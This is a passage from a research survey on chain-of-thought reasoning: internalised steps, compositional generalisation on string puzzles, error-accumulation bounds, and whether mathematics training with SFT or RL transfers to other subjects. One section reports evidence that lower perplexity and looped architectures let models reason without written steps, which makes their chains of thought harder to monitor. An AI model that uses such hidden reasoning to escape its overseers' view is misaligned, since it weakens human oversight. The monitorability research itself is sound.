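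They then trained a new model without written steps, adding a loss for predicting $\hat{c}_k$ from its activations, and it reached perfect accuracy. So for multiplication, the written steps seem to help mainly during training, by pointing the model towards intermediate results it would not have found from the answers alone. The model also seems to use a different method from the written one. The training examples multiply the whole first number by one digit of the second at a time, while the model combines individual digits, many of them in parallel. This would explain how a network with few layers can do a calculation with many written steps, since the number of layers limits only the steps that depend on one another.

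### Training on the conclusions alone

A cruder method drops all the steps at once. The model answers each question several times using a slower process, such as a chain of thought. The developer then fine-tunes the same model to give the most common answer directly, without the steps, so no answer key is needed.

The method worked with Llama-2-70B-chat, a 2023 model, on several tasks where the slower method mainly clarified the question or organised a judgement. On the last-letters task, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 98.0%, well above the 44.5% reached by the slower method, in which the model rephrased the question before answering. On the coin problem, accuracy rose from 56.1% to 75.7%, close to the slower method's 77.2%. The model also learned to ignore irrelevant opinions in a question and to judge which of two responses was better.

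It failed on GSM8K, where the slower method was an ordinary chain of thought. Only 56.8% of the training answers were correct, which probably contributed to the failure. A final number also gives little information about the intermediate results, and the multiplication experiments suggest that a model may need to learn those first.

### Later work on unwritten steps

*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives a theoretical analysis of gradual removal on parity, the coin problem in mathematical form. Parity suits the method because a model can combine the entries in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Training can therefore remove a whole level of steps at a time, so 16 entries need only four stages. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) reports that, in practice, internalised steps work poorly on problems unlike those in training. A high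 score on familiar problems may therefore overstate what the model has learned.

Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit*, made the problems gradually harder instead of shortening the written steps. They fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B on search problems that required looking further and further ahead to choose the right next move. The model reached 98% accuracy on problems that required looking up to 256 steps ahead, compared with 45% after the same amount of training without the gradual increase. Models trained this way also did better on 11 tests of reasoning in ordinary language. The aim is to improve the choice of each written step, so that the model makes fewer wrong turns and its chain of thought gets shorter.

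Other methods, which *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) builds on, keep the steps but replace the written tokens with lists of numbers that the model feeds back into itself. The model can still use one result to compute the next, but a person can't read the steps.

### Unwritten reasoning in stronger models

Models can also get better at solving problems without written steps when nobody has trained them to drop the steps. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that this ability improves as a base model's perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

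$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens. The basic aim of pretraining is to lower perplexity, so progress in pretraining tends to bring more unwritten reasoning. OpenAI expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought, though it calls its measures imperfect proxies.

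*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a LessWrong post by draganover (2026), collects further evidence that fine-tuned models can do more without written steps when their base models have lower perplexity. This correlation doesn't isolate the effect of better prediction itself, because models with lower perplexity often also have more layers and more training data.

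OpenAI found that some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. draganover gives the example of looped transformers, which pass each token through the same layers more than once, and cites a news report that GPT-6 Astra is one. Looping lets a model carry out more dependent steps before it writes anything.

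## Does a learned procedure extend to unseen kinds of problem?

A model that reasons by default may reason well only on problems like those in its training data. To test this, researchers need to know exactly what the data contained, which is practically impossible for a model trained on much of the internet. So they invent simple tasks, leave some combinations of operations out of training, and test models on the omitted combinations.

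Models can recombine familiar steps fairly well if their training included each one in many settings, but they do much worse when a step or its setting is new. In one study, accuracy fell from 100% to almost zero on a new pair of familiar operations. In another, a model trained on chains of three operations solved most chains of nine. Much of the difference probably comes from how varied the training was.

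### Letter puzzles with known training data

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, built puzzles from four-letter strings and two operations. F1 replaces each letter with the one 13 places further on in the alphabet, and F2 moves the first letter to the end. Each training example has three parts:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Question | APPL F1 F2 |
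| Written step, with the operation still to do | NCCY F2 |
| Answer | CCYN |

Their default model was a tiny version of GPT-2 with about 68,000 parameters, trained from scratch on these puzzles alone. Two operations allow only four ordered pairs, so it is easy to list what each model had seen before its test on F1 F1:

| Pairs in the training data | Fully correct chains on F1 F1 |
|---|---|
| F1 F1 | 100% |
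| F1 F2, F2 F1 and F2 F2 | Almost none |
| F1 F2 only | 0% |
| F2 F2 only | 0% |

A model trained only on F1 F2 was given HUSP F1 F1. It correctly turned HUSP into UHFC, but then wrote F2 as the remaining operation and moved the first letter to the end. A model that sees the same two instructions throughout training can learn to produce the right answers without using them, so the last two rows are weak evidence about procedures learned from varied examples. The second row is stronger evidence, because that model had seen F1 in both positions. It wrote the intermediate step correctly but gave the wrong answer.

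A model could also reach a correct answer through a wrong chain. F1 and F2 give the same result in either order, so a model trained on F1 F2 answered F2 F1 correctly but with the wrong intermediate step. Zhao and colleagues then added F3, which reverses the string. The order of F2 and F3 changes the result, and a model trained only on F2 F3 scored 0% on F3 F2.

Accuracy fell to zero on strings with unfamiliar letters, and even on strings with familiar letters in a new order. A model trained on four-letter strings scored 0% on strings of two, three, five or six letters. For example, when the question contained IGLLQ, its answer had only four letters. Inserting, deleting or replacing parts of the question also lowered accuracy, and insertions lowered it most.

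A little fine-tuning fixed some of these failures. The model quickly learned an unseen pair of operations when new examples made up about 0.015% of the data. With new strings, it recovered well only if the fine-tuning examples closely resembled the test strings. Zhao and colleagues call fine-tuning a patch that slightly widens the range of familiar problems. But the model needed so few examples that it may already have known the operations and mainly needed to learn that the instructions could vary.

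The study includes a theorem, in which $\Delta$ measures how far the test data are from the training data and $\Lambda$ is a constant:

$$R_{\text{test}} \le R_{\text{train}} + \Lambda \Delta + \text{a term that shrinks with more data}$$

$R$ is the average loss. The formula gives only an upper limit, so failure is possible but not inevitable when $\Delta$ is large. The evidence for a "mirage" therefore has to come from the experiments.

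### Whether the puzzles represent large models

In the blog post *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke argues that the study's model is too small and its task too simple to support conclusions about reasoning models. The puzzles contain no ordinary language, and each has a fixed sequence of operations, so the model never has to choose between approaches or abandon a bad one. Goedecke also points out that people reason worse outside their field. That is a fair objection to calling the models' reasoning fake, but it doesn't explain why such small changes caused such large drops in performance.

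The current version of the study partly answers the objection about size. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in models of up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch. They also fine-tuned two pretrained models on the puzzles:

| Test after fine-tuning on two-operation puzzles | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs from the training data | 100% | 100% |
| A new pair, after training on the other three | 8.5% | 0.01% |
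| A new pair, after training on only one | 0% | 0% |
| One operation | 0% | 0% |
| Three operations | 0% | 0.26% |
| Familiar puzzles with 5% noise | 32.3% | 10.0% |
| Familiar puzzles with 30% noise | 1.1% | 0.2% |

Size alone doesn't prevent the failure. But the fine-tuning ran for 24,000 steps of 128 examples, about 3 million in total, all following a few fixed patterns. A model that can apply two operations but not one has probably learned a fixed template. The experiment shows that narrow training can make even a capable model rigid. It provides less evidence about models trained on a wide range of problems, and none about whether checking and backtracking would help.

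### Why single steps can be enough

Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, ask what happens if a model has learned the individual steps but has never seen the whole task. Suppose the task has $T$ steps, including the final answer, and each step is $k$ tokens long. Let $R_i(\psi)$ be the average loss of model $\psi$ on step $i$ when everything before that step is correct. Let $R(F_\psi)$ be its average loss on the final answer when it has to continue from its own steps. Their Theorem 1 is

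$$R(F_\psi) \le \frac{Bk}{\log 2} \sum_{i=1}^{T} R_i(\psi)$$

where $B$ is the largest loss that a single token can incur. In words, the final loss is at most a constant times the sum of the losses on the individual steps. The constant doesn't depend on the number of steps, although the sum can still grow as the chain gets longer.

The proof is based on the first mistake in a chain. If a model that always picks the most probable token picks a wrong one, the right token had a probability of at most one half, so the loss on that token is at least $\log 2$. This adds at least $(\log 2)/k$ to the step's average loss. A model with a low loss on every step can therefore make such mistakes only rarely, and when it does, the final loss is at most $B$.

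The theorem explains how composition can work, but it is too loose to predict accuracy. Since no loss can exceed $B$, its upper limit on the loss is informative only when the step losses add up to less than $(\log 2)/k$. For steps of ten tokens, their sum must be below about 0.07.

### Longer chains from familiar operations

Liang and colleagues tested the idea on Atom-Task, which has five operations on strings of Greek letters. A model can reverse the string, double every symbol, delete consecutive repeats, move the first symbol to the end, or swap symbols in fixed pairs (α with β, γ with δ, ε with ω). Each written step records the current string and the operations still to do. For example:

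| Step | String | Still to do |
|---|---|---|
| Start | α γ | double, reverse, swap |
| 1 | α α γ γ | reverse, swap |
| 2 | γ γ α α | swap |
| 3 | δ δ β β | nothing |

They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on about 5,000 operations in total, presented singly or in short chains. The comparison models learned to give only the final string. The table shows accuracy on unseen problems:

| Training data | Format | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
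|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | Written steps | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Chains of three | Written steps | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
| Chains of three and five | Written steps | 100% | 97.9% | 94.0% | 90.4% |
| Single operations | Answer only | 10.9% | 7.0% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Chains of three | Answer only | 75.9% | 30.2% | 11.0% | 5.1% |
| Chains of three and five | Answer only | 51.0% | 26.6% | 12.2% | 5.7% |

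After training only on single operations, the model could combine three of them but usually failed to combine nine. The same amount of training on short chains of operations worked much better.

In another experiment, one operation appeared only in single-step examples, while the others also appeared in chains. Accuracy on nine-step problems was still between 67% and 87%, depending on the operation. The model could therefore use an operation in a long chain after training on it only in isolation, provided its training included chains of other operations.

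Accuracy was also higher when each written step included the work still to be done. When Liang and colleagues removed the remaining operations and the input string from each step, average accuracy fell from 96.9% to 95.6% on three-step problems and from 85.4% to 67.6% on seven-step problems. This fits the theorem, which assumes that the current text contains everything needed for the next step.

Unlike the tiny GPT-2 model, Qwen3-4B had extensive earlier training, which may have included reversing lists and following sequences of instructions. Some of its ability to combine operations could come from that training. The answer-only results show that it couldn't do these tasks well without written steps, but they don't show that it learned to chain steps during fine-tuning.

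Liang and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on 30,000 problems from MetaMathQA, a set of mathematics training problems, and tested them on GSM8K:

| Model | Before training | Trained with steps | Trained on answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 2.5% | 39.1% | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.4% | 79.2% | 19.4% |

Training on problems that differed from GSM8K in topic, number of steps or size of answer lowered accuracy by less than 3 points. But Liang and colleagues describe this as a shift within one family of problems, so the result doesn't show whether reasoning transfers between real subjects.

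### How errors accumulate

If a model gets each step right independently with probability $1-p$ and never corrects a mistake, it gets all $T$ steps right with probability $(1-p)^T$. With 99% accuracy per step, a 20-step chain is right with probability $0.99^{20} \approx 0.818$, or about 82% of the time. The table gives other cases:

| Accuracy per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
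| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

Adding up the error rates, much as Theorem 1 adds up the losses, gives 20 × 1% = 20%, close to the true failure rate of 18%. Liang and colleagues use an example of this kind, in which one mistake always spoils the answer, to show that the sum in their theorem can't be avoided in general. A model that caught and fixed half of its mistakes would fail on the 20-step chain only about 10% of the time.

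Accumulated errors explain only part of the drop in accuracy on longer Atom-Task problems. The model trained on single operations solved 91.8% of three-step problems. A nine-step problem is three such runs in a row, so at the same reliability the model should have solved $0.918^3 \approx 77\%$ of them, but it solved 22.3%. For the model trained on chains of three, the same calculation predicts 98%, but the actual figure was 79.3%. The individual steps must have become harder in longer problems, perhaps because the lists of remaining operations were longer than any in training. Repeated doubling could also have made the strings longer.

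A corollary to the theorem covers this case. Let $Q_i$ be the kind of step the model saw in training and $D_i$ the kind that the new task requires. Leaving out the terms for limited data, the limit becomes

$$R(F_\psi) \le \frac{Bk}{\log 2} \left[ \sum_{i=1}^{T} R_{Q_i}(\psi) + \sum_{i=1}^{T} \text{disc}(D_i, Q_i) \right]$$

The extra term, $\text{disc}(D_i, Q_i)$, is the largest difference between a model's losses on the two kinds of step, across all models of the type under study. If the steps are the same as in training, the term is zero. If they are very different, the limit guarantees nothing, however well the model learned its training steps.

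### Familiar steps in unfamiliar surroundings

The extra term helps explain the failure on F1 F1. The model had been trained on both operations, but never on a question with F1 twice. The last step was therefore new to the model, even though a person would call it the same operation as before.

More varied training can prevent this even in very small models. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained three-layer transformers from scratch on six operations instead of two. They trained on 80% of the possible sequences of a given length and tested on the rest. Models that wrote their steps were nearly perfect on the unseen sequences, even when each sequence had only two operations. So neither small size nor training from scratch is enough to explain why Zhao's model failed.

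Pruthi and colleagues then made the training data less balanced, so that an operation appeared often in some positions and rarely in others. Accuracy fell steadily as the difference between training and test grew. Changing the number of operations also reduced accuracy, and models that wrote out their steps did well only near the lengths in their training data. The Blocksworld prompts had a similar limit.

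In some of these tests, models trained only on final answers seemed to handle unseen sequences, but mostly those that had the same effect as a sequence in the training data. When Pruthi and colleagues removed these duplicates, accuracy dropped to nearly zero. Benchmarks that count every unseen sequence as a new problem can therefore overstate generalisation.

The training method matters as well. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, fine-tuned a model on chains of three string operations and tested it on unseen chains of four. They then continued training with RL, rewarding only the final string:

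| Training | Accuracy on unseen chains of four |
|---|---|
| SFT on chains of three | 4.8% |
| The same, then RL on single operations | 14.8% |
| The same, then RL on chains of three | 42.6% |

SFT on chains of three worked far better on Atom-Task, so it doesn't always fail in this way. The tasks differ in too many ways to tell why. In Kong's tasks, for example, a later step may need the results of several earlier ones. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) also found that SFT on a combined task gave poor results outside the training data. It recommends using SFT to teach the separate skills and RL to combine them, whereas Kong and colleagues got better results when SFT itself used chains. Both studies suggest that a model needs to know each operation and also to practise combining them.

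### When a chain costs more than it gains

Writing steps can turn an unfamiliar question into familiar ones, but it also creates more chances to go wrong. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought*, separate these effects with the example of 7 × 26. The chain consists of four smaller questions:

| Question | Correct chain | Chain with one mistake |
|---|---|---|
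| Multiply 7 by the first digit of 26 | 7 × 2 = 14 | 7 × 2 = 15 |
| Multiply the result by 10 | 10 × 14 = 140 | 10 × 15 = 150 |
| Multiply 7 by the second digit | 7 × 6 = 42 | 7 × 6 = 42 |
| Add the two results | 140 + 42 = 182 | 150 + 42 = 192 |

A model trained only on single-digit products, multiplication by 10 and addition could follow the correct chain without having seen a problem like 7 × 26. The last column shows how a mistake in one step can carry through to later ones. The model adds 150 and 42 correctly, but the 150 should be 140, because multiplying by 10 turned an earlier error of 1 into an error of 10.

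Zhang and colleagues prove that the average error of a chain is at most the error on the final question when all the earlier steps are correct, plus the extra error from reaching the wrong final question. If this sum is smaller than the error of answering directly, the chain improves accuracy. When a model already answers a type of question well, steps have little error to remove and can easily add more than they remove.

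How fast the cost grows depends on two sensitivities. Let $\phi$ measure how much the model's answer can change when the question changes slightly, and $\delta$ how much the next question can change when the earlier questions and answers do. For a chain of $K$ steps, if $\phi$ is at least 1 or $\delta$ is at most 1, the cost is proportional to

$$\phi\delta \times \left(1 + \phi\delta + (\phi\delta)^2 + \dots + (\phi\delta)^{K-2}\right)$$

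in the worst case. With 20 steps, the sum in brackets is about 2 when $\phi\delta = 0.5$, exactly 19 when $\phi\delta = 1$, and about 4,400 when $\phi\delta = 1.5$. Errors can therefore level off, build up steadily or explode. When $\phi$ is below 1 and $\delta$ above 1, a different formula applies, and errors can grow exponentially even though the model itself dampens them.

The chain's error has no useful limit if the model's answers, the rule for choosing the next question or the measure of error can jump after a tiny change. Zhang and colleagues construct cases in which a model is almost exactly right on every question and exactly right on the correct final question, yet the chain produces the largest possible error. These are worst cases, so they don't show how often real chains fail this badly.

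The theory also assumes that the rule for choosing the next question is available from the start. In Atom-Task the problem lists the operations in order, and for 7 × 26 the method is fixed. A model facing an unfamiliar problem may have to work out which steps to take, and practice carrying out known steps may not teach it how.

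## Does reasoning trained on mathematics carry over to other subjects?

String puzzles can't show whether training on mathematics helps a model with law or medicine, because questions in those subjects don't list the operations that lead to the answer. Experiments on real subjects suggest that the benefit partly carries over. RL on mathematics tends to help with coding and science but does little for law, finance and medicine. SFT on a teacher model's mathematical traces can also raise science scores, but it often lowers scores on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. Some of that drop seems to come from the form of the answers rather than lost ability.

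### Rationales for a thousand tasks

Early work relied on a wide variety of tasks. Google's Flan training data covered more than 1,800 tasks but had written steps for only nine datasets. For *The COT COLLECTION*, Kim, Joo and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's Codex model write 1.84 million rationales for 1,060 of the tasks. They showed Codex the answer to each question before asking for the reasoning, much like the retries in STaR. They counted each prompt applied to a dataset as a task, so the collection covers fewer than 1,060 kinds of problem.

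They then fine-tuned two Flan-T5 models on the rationales and tested them on 27 unseen datasets from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult problems about logic, dates, ambiguous sentences and much else:

| Model | Answering directly | Writing steps |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 3B, before | 37.1% | 34.1% |
| Flan-T5 3B, after | 36.2% | 38.4% |
| Flan-T5 11B, before | 41.0% | 38.6% |
| Flan-T5 11B, after | 42.6% | 42.2% |

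Before this training, both models did worse when they wrote steps. Training raised their scores with steps by 4.3 and 3.6 points. Comparing each model's better format before training with its better format afterward gives smaller gains of 1.3 points for the 3B model and 1.6 for the 11B model. The effect also varied by task. With written steps, the 11B model's score rose from 51.6% to 65.6% on evaluating true-or-false expressions but fell from 66.4% to 55.4% on puzzles about the order of three objects.

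The benefit extended to new tasks, but step-by-step reasoning did not become native. Kim and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" in both training and testing. They also forced the models to write at least eight tokens of reasoning in the tests, because small models often wrote none even with that instruction. Because the data included so many kinds of task, the experiment can't show how training on one subject affects performance in another.

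### Memorising and generalising

Much of the later debate is about whether SFT and RL differ in how far they generalise. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared them on two tasks whose rules could be changed between training and testing. In GeneralPoints, a card game, the model has to write an equation that combines the values of four cards to make 24. In V-IRL, it navigates city streets from images.

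In GeneralPoints, a king might count as 10 in training and 13 in the test. If the hand is 2, 4, 8 and king and the target is 24, the training rule allows 10 + 8 + 4 + 2. Under the test rule that sum gives 27, but 13 × 2 − 8 ÷ 4 = 24. A model that has learned to search for combinations can find the new equation, while one that has memorised the king's value as 10 will keep giving the old one.

The RL-trained models coped with new rules and visual changes, while the SFT models did poorly on both. But Chu and colleagues applied RL to models that had already gone through SFT, which they found necessary to stabilise the output format, so the comparison is between SFT alone and SFT followed by RL. A new rule in a familiar game is also a much smaller change than a new subject. Later experiments have found conditions under which SFT on reasoning traces generalises too.

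### An audit of published models

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open-weight reasoning models on three groups of four benchmarks. The first group covers mathematics, and the second covers other reasoning (science, programming, planning and healthcare exams). The third, which they call non-reasoning, includes IFEval and questions about a passage of text.

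To compare models, they defined a Transferability Index (TI). It starts from the average relative gain over a group $g$ of $n$ benchmarks:

$$G_g = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( \frac{a_i}{s_i} - 1 \right)$$

Here $s_i$ is the score on benchmark $i$ before training and $a_i$ is the score after it. The index divides this by the gain in mathematics:

$$\text{TI}_g = 100 \times \frac{G_g}{G_{\text{math}}}$$

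If a model's mathematics scores double and its scores in another group rise by a fifth, its index for that group is 20. If mathematics improved, a negative index means the other scores fell.

All nine SFT models in their main comparison had a negative index on the non-reasoning tasks, while five of the six RL models had a positive one. Four of the models illustrate why this is weaker evidence than it appears:

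| Model | Starting model | Training | TI, other reasoning | TI, non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | SFT | 24.6 | −34.6 |
| SimpleRL-7B | Qwen2.5-7B (base) | RL | 10.0 | 11.4 |
| LIMO-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT | 16.8 | −6.7 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B (base) | RL | 15.8 | −6.8 |

Seven of the nine SFT models started from instruction-tuned models, while all six RL models started from base models, whose scores had less room to fall. On IFEval, the SFT model OpenThinker2-7B fell from 80.0% to 47.7%, and the RL model SimpleRL-7B rose from 47.4% to 48.4%. The two ended up about equally good at following instructions, but the index makes the first look like a failure of transfer and the second like a success.

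The two larger models have almost the same non-reasoning index, although LIMO-32B lost 3 points on IFEval and DAPO-Qwen-32B lost 24. DAPO's index stays close to zero because its relative gain in mathematics was so large (from 3.7% to 34.7% on AIME 2025). The IFEval score listed for DAPO's base model, 83.8%, is oddly higher than the instruction-tuned version's, so the true loss may be smaller.

### The same mathematics problems with SFT and RL

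Huan and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment with one starting model, Qwen3-14B-Base, and one set of 47,000 mathematics problems. For SFT, they collected correct solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, once with its reasoning mode on and once with it off. The reasoning mode gives long traces. For RL, they used GRPO and rewarded correct answers.

| Benchmark | Base model | SFT, long traces | SFT, reasoning mode off | RL |
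|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0% | 52.0% | 16.0% | 55.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3% | 37.0% | 13.0% | 38.0% |
| MATH500 | 60.4% | 85.0% | 77.2% | 87.8% |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 27.9% | 25.0% | 22.7% | 33.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 48.7% | 57.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 23.5% | 40.6% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 69.3% | 65.4% |
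| HeadQA (healthcare exams) | 37.6% | 34.8% | 35.0% | 40.2% |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0% | 1.7% | 5.3% | 28.2% |
| MC-TACO (timing of everyday events) | 67.7% | 38.2% | 66.1% | 74.0% |
| IFEval (instructions) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 41.4% | 70.0% |
| HaluEval (spotting false content) | 35.7% | 2.3% | 3.3% | 40.7% |

RL on mathematics improved every score. SFT on long traces did nearly as well on most mathematics benchmarks and on science, but it lowered scores on programming, healthcare and all four non-reasoning benchmarks.

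The index is a poor summary of these results. For other reasoning tasks, the 2025 version of the paper gives an index of 79.6 for RL and 68.6 for SFT on long traces, but recalculating it from the paper's own scores gives about 84 and 86, which puts SFT slightly ahead. The printed 68.6 is also the SFT model's ACPBench score, so it may be a copying error. The recalculated RL figure comes from relative gains of 3.28, 3.09, 0.45 and 0.21 on the mathematics benchmarks (mean 1.76) and 0.35, 0.37, 5.11 and 0.07 on other reasoning (mean 1.48), since 1.48 / 1.76 is about 0.84.

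ACPBench, a planning benchmark, accounts for nearly all of both indices, and the base model scored only 10.7% on it. Without ACPBench, the index falls to 15 for RL and −0.5 for SFT. These lower values seem more accurate, because the planning gain probably has little to do with mathematics. The base model's score is below what random guessing usually gives on multiple-choice questions, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer. The model trained with the teacher's reasoning mode off also had the highest planning score, though it barely improved on AIME.

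The paper's non-reasoning figures, +29.3 for RL and −41.2 for SFT on long traces, do match its scores. CoQA similarly raises the RL figure here. Without it, the index is about +5 for RL and −37 for SFT, so the evidence that RL preserved these abilities is stronger than the evidence that it improved them.

Dividing by the gain in mathematics can also reverse the ranking of two models. The model trained with reasoning mode off has a lower non-reasoning index (−250.2) than the long-trace model, although its average score on these tasks fell less. This is because its gain in mathematics was so small.

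### Lost ability or unreadable answers

Forgetting alone can't easily explain a score of 2.3% on HaluEval, since a model that guessed whether each item was accurate should get about half right. Most of the answers must have been missing or in a form that the test program couldn't read.

Scores for the official Qwen3-14B, whose reasoning can be switched on or off, support this explanation. With reasoning off, it scored 90.5% on IFEval and 70.7% on HaluEval. With reasoning on, the same weights scored 42.9% and 5.5%. The model had clearly not lost the ability to follow instructions, so either the reasoning interfered with its answers or the tests handled long responses badly.

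Huan and colleagues give an example of one such failure. The models had to write a resignation email to a boss, but first repeat the request with nothing before it. The RL-trained model repeated the request and wrote a polite resignation. The SFT model broke the rule by beginning with "Okay, so I need to write an email", then went over the instructions for thousands of tokens without writing the email. This is still a failure for the user, even if the model could have written the email without the reasoning. It also shows how reasoning can become native on tasks where it does harm.

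Broader training data didn't fix the problem. A second comparison from the same base model used 232,000 examples covering mathematics, chemistry, business and other subjects. The SFT version fell from 69.2% to 31.7% on IFEval, while the RL version rose to 72.0%. On GPQA-Diamond, SFT added 1.3 points and RL added 13.5.

### How far training moves a model

The researchers suspected that SFT does more collateral damage because it changes the model more, and they measured the change in three ways.

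They first looked at activations. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which a set of data varies most, and they used it to reduce each layer's activations to two coordinates. They averaged these over all layers and measured how far the average moved during training:

| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, reasoning mode off | 21.4 | 10.9 | 113.7 |
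| SFT, long traces | 19.2 | 6.7 | 38.2 |
| RL | 8.5 | 3.5 | 36.9 |

RL shifted the model least in every group of tasks. But on non-reasoning tasks, where RL's scores differed most from those of SFT on long traces, the two shifts were almost the same (36.9 for RL and 38.2 for SFT). The size of the shift therefore can't explain the difference in scores.

The other two measures concern the model's output. The KL divergence from the base model on IFEval was 0.019 after RL and 0.283 after SFT with reasoning mode off. On MATH500 it was 0.084 after RL and 0.372 after SFT. The RL run had no KL penalty, so its objective did not explicitly keep the model close to the base model.

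For the third measure, they had a trained model write a response and checked how the base model ranked each token. If the trained model's first choice was the base model's fourth, the token had moved three places. The average shift was 0.98 places after RL and 10.6 after SFT with reasoning mode off. On a puzzle about the weights of imaginary objects, 15 tokens had moved in the RL model's response and 390 in the response of an SFT model, many of them words like "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively". Both models got the right answer. The counts exaggerate the difference because the SFT model's response was much longer, so more tokens could move.

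The comparison is also weak because the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was 50 times higher for SFT than for RL. Learning rates for the two methods aren't directly comparable, but SFT at a lower rate might have changed the model less and done less damage.

### Whose text the model learns from

SFT on a teacher's traces differs from RL in both the training signal and who wrote the text, and the 2025 experiment changed both at once. The 2026 version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* adds ablations, which change one ingredient at a time, and revises the conclusion. It identifies the key mechanism behind transfer as on-policy fine-tuning, in which the model trains on text it generated itself, whether the signal comes from RL or supervised learning. A developer could therefore keep the benefit without RL, for example through on-policy distillation.

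Other experiments also indicate that training on a model's own text limits forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2026) reports that RL caused less forgetting than SFT in Llama and Qwen models on instruction-following, general knowledge and arithmetic, while matching or exceeding SFT on the task being trained. It also investigates the role of on-policy data. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026) found that the amount of forgetting depends on the KL divergence between the trained and base models, measured on the new task. They argue that on-policy RL favours solutions close to the base model, while SFT can move the model arbitrarily far from it.

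A simple example shows why. Suppose a base model tackles a type of problem with a wrong method 60% of the time, with correct method A 30% of the time and with correct method B 10% of the time. If RL removes the wrong method and leaves the other two in proportion, the model uses A 75% of the time and B 25%. Its KL divergence from the base model is

$$0.75 \log\frac{0.75}{0.3} + 0.25 \log\frac{0.25}{0.1} = \log 2.5 \approx 0.92$$

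which is the smallest possible for a model that always uses a correct method. SFT on a teacher that always uses B gives $\log(1/0.1) \approx 2.30$. Both models are now always right, but the second has moved much further from where it started. Real RL won't keep the proportions exactly.

This better explains why a model keeps its old abilities than why it gains new ones. A model that changes little during training will forget little, but that doesn't explain why training on mathematics should improve its programming.

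### Which subjects gain from RL

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reached a less optimistic conclusion about RL. They compared 18 open-weight models with the models they were trained from, on 16 benchmarks in mathematics, code and "knowledge-intensive reasoning", which covers law, finance, medicine and checking facts against tables. Their averages weight each benchmark by its number of problems.

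Across 18 models, reinforcement learning raised accuracy by an average of 2.9 points in the domains a model had trained on and lowered it by 3.2 points elsewhere. Eight of the models got worse even in their own domains, so they had no gains to transfer. Results varied widely even within one model family. Outside its training domain, the 7-billion-parameter Absolute Zero Reasoner-Coder lost 23 points, while the 14-billion-parameter version gained 24.

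Models trained only on mathematics gained 2.2 points in mathematics and 4.8 in code, while those trained only on code gained 9.5 points in code and 15.4 in mathematics. But scores on knowledge-intensive reasoning fell by an average of 0.3 points across all the models trained on mathematics, code or both.

These models differ in their starting points, algorithms and data, so Hu and colleagues also trained three of their own. All three started from DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model and went through GRPO with the same settings, each on 40,000 problems from a single domain:

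| Training data | Effect on mathematics | Effect on code | Effect on knowledge-intensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Gain | Gain | Loss |
| Code | Weaker, less consistent transfer | Gain | Loss |
| Knowledge-intensive problems | Gain | No noticeable loss | Loss |

The last row is surprising because the model improved in mathematics while getting worse at the kind of problem it had practised. Hu and colleagues suggest that less structured reasoning includes the skills that mathematics needs. A simpler explanation is that almost any further RL might have made the starting model's mathematics more reliable, because DeepSeek had built it from a small mathematics model and trained it on long reasoning traces. The model may also have lacked the facts to do well in law or medicine, which practice in reasoning can't supply.

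They then repeated the mathematics run with another algorithm, DAPO, and with a general-purpose model:

| Starting model | Algorithm | Change in mathematics | Change in the other two domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | GRPO | +3.1 points | −1.8 points |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DAPO | +4.0 points | −1.3 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | GRPO | +6.5 points | +1.4 points |

Hu and colleagues emphasise the gap between the two columns, which is about 5 points in every row. The gap is a fair measure of how specialised the gains are, but the Llama model also improved outside mathematics by a statistically significant amount. The last column combines code with knowledge-intensive reasoning, and scores on these moved in opposite directions in the first run. The gap widened during training and then levelled off, so longer training made the gains more specialised up to a point.

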